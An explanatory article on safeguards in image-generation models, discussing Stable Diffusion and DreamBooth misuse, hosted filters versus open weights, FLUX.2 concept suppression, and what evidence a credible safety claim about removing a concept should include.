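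Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on poorly filtered web data and released the weights, which left it with no practical way to enforce its output filter or its terms of use. A month after the release, a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth let users teach the model a person's appearance from three to five photographs. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making non-consensual intimate images.

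The two releases differed in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering the data. DreamBooth shows a limit of erasing people by name. Someone with a few photographs of a person can train the model to associate a new word with that person, even if the model never learned their name or an edit has erased it.

Filters on a hosted service are the easiest safeguard to adapt. They can check the prompt, the uploaded photograph and the result together, and the company can update them as soon as someone reports a way around them. Black Forest Labs reports that in further tests with Cinder, standard moderation removed nearly all the failures that remained in FLUX.2. For a hosted service, editing the model is therefore useful mainly for catching some of what the filters miss.

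Black Forest Labs supplies filters for people who download FLUX.2 [dev] and may check at random whether known deployers use them or review images manually. These checks could influence businesses that want to follow the licence, but they can't cover people who use the model privately. AI Forensics also found almost no filters in the Spaces it examined, which suggests that many app developers won't add them unless required to. In private use and in apps without filters, filtered training data and changes to the weights are the main technical protections left.

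Safeguards in open weights may still be useful even though a skilled person can remove them. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the added difficulty reduces harm, since most people who misuse these models depend on tools that others have made easy to use. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how widely modified versions circulate. One expert can remove a safeguard and share the result with thousands of people, so platforms that host models and adapters also have to take down those made for abuse.

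OpenAI and Google offer their main image generators as hosted services and keep the weights private. Outsiders can't compare the weights before and after an edit, so they depend on what the companies publish. Kamachee and colleagues list no edit to the trained weights in their summary of the safeguards OpenAI reported for DALL-E 2. That model dates from 2022, so the summary doesn't show what either company does now. Even if a company fully described an edit, outsiders would find its effect hard to measure, because every test would also pass through the service's filters.

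### What a well-supported claim would state

A developer that describes a model as safe, or a concept as removed, should give enough detail for someone else to check the claim. The FLUX.2 account provides some of what is needed:

| Element | What the developer should state | What the FLUX.2 account provides |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | the exact files tested, including text encoders, adapters and any filters | five named models, but one range of reductions for all of them |
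| Concept | what counts as a failure, and which inputs the claim covers | criteria for human judges, covering text and uploaded pictures |
| Tests | who ran them, the number of prompts and attempts, failure rates before and after, and whether the final prompts were new | an outside firm and about 3,800 prompts, with relative reductions |
| Side effects | changes in similar concepts, composition and image quality | a general quality rating compared with rival models |
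| Resistance to retraining | the kinds of fine-tuning tried, their length, and the failure rate afterwards | not measured |

The tested version matters because a small change, such as adding an adapter or replacing the text encoder, can alter the result. A distilled copy may also behave differently. Developers who test an open-weight model with filters should also report results without them.

Measuring the side effects of an edit requires comparing the same model before and after it. The quality rating for FLUX.2 shows that the finished models compete well with others, but it does not show whether suppressing nudity made them worse at drawing swimmers, breastfeeding or medical illustrations. The most informative tests would cover the concepts closest to the target, where earlier studies found the most damage.

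To check whether the safety edit survives retraining, the developer should fine-tune the released model on harmless images and repeat the safety tests. If the law and its ethics rules permit, the developer should also try to restore the target deliberately and record how much data and computation this takes. Developers can't ask the public to repeat such tests for child sexual abuse material, so an authorised outside tester is especially important there.

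A specific claim might read, with invented numbers: "Version 1.2, without filters, produced a realistic nude image of the person in an uploaded photograph in 6 of 3,000 attempts, compared with 900 before the edit. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless portraits, it did so in 45 of 3,000. Accuracy on prompts for clothed people fell from 91% to 88%." A reader could repeat these measurements and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular use.

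The wording of a safety claim should match the tests behind it. Low failure rates on prompts and photographs support the claim that a model rarely produces the targeted content under those conditions. To claim that an edit lasts, a developer also needs test results from after the model is retrained. Saying that a concept has been "removed" is a stronger claim, because it implies that no practical input or modification can bring the concept back. A finite set of tests can make that more plausible but can't prove it.
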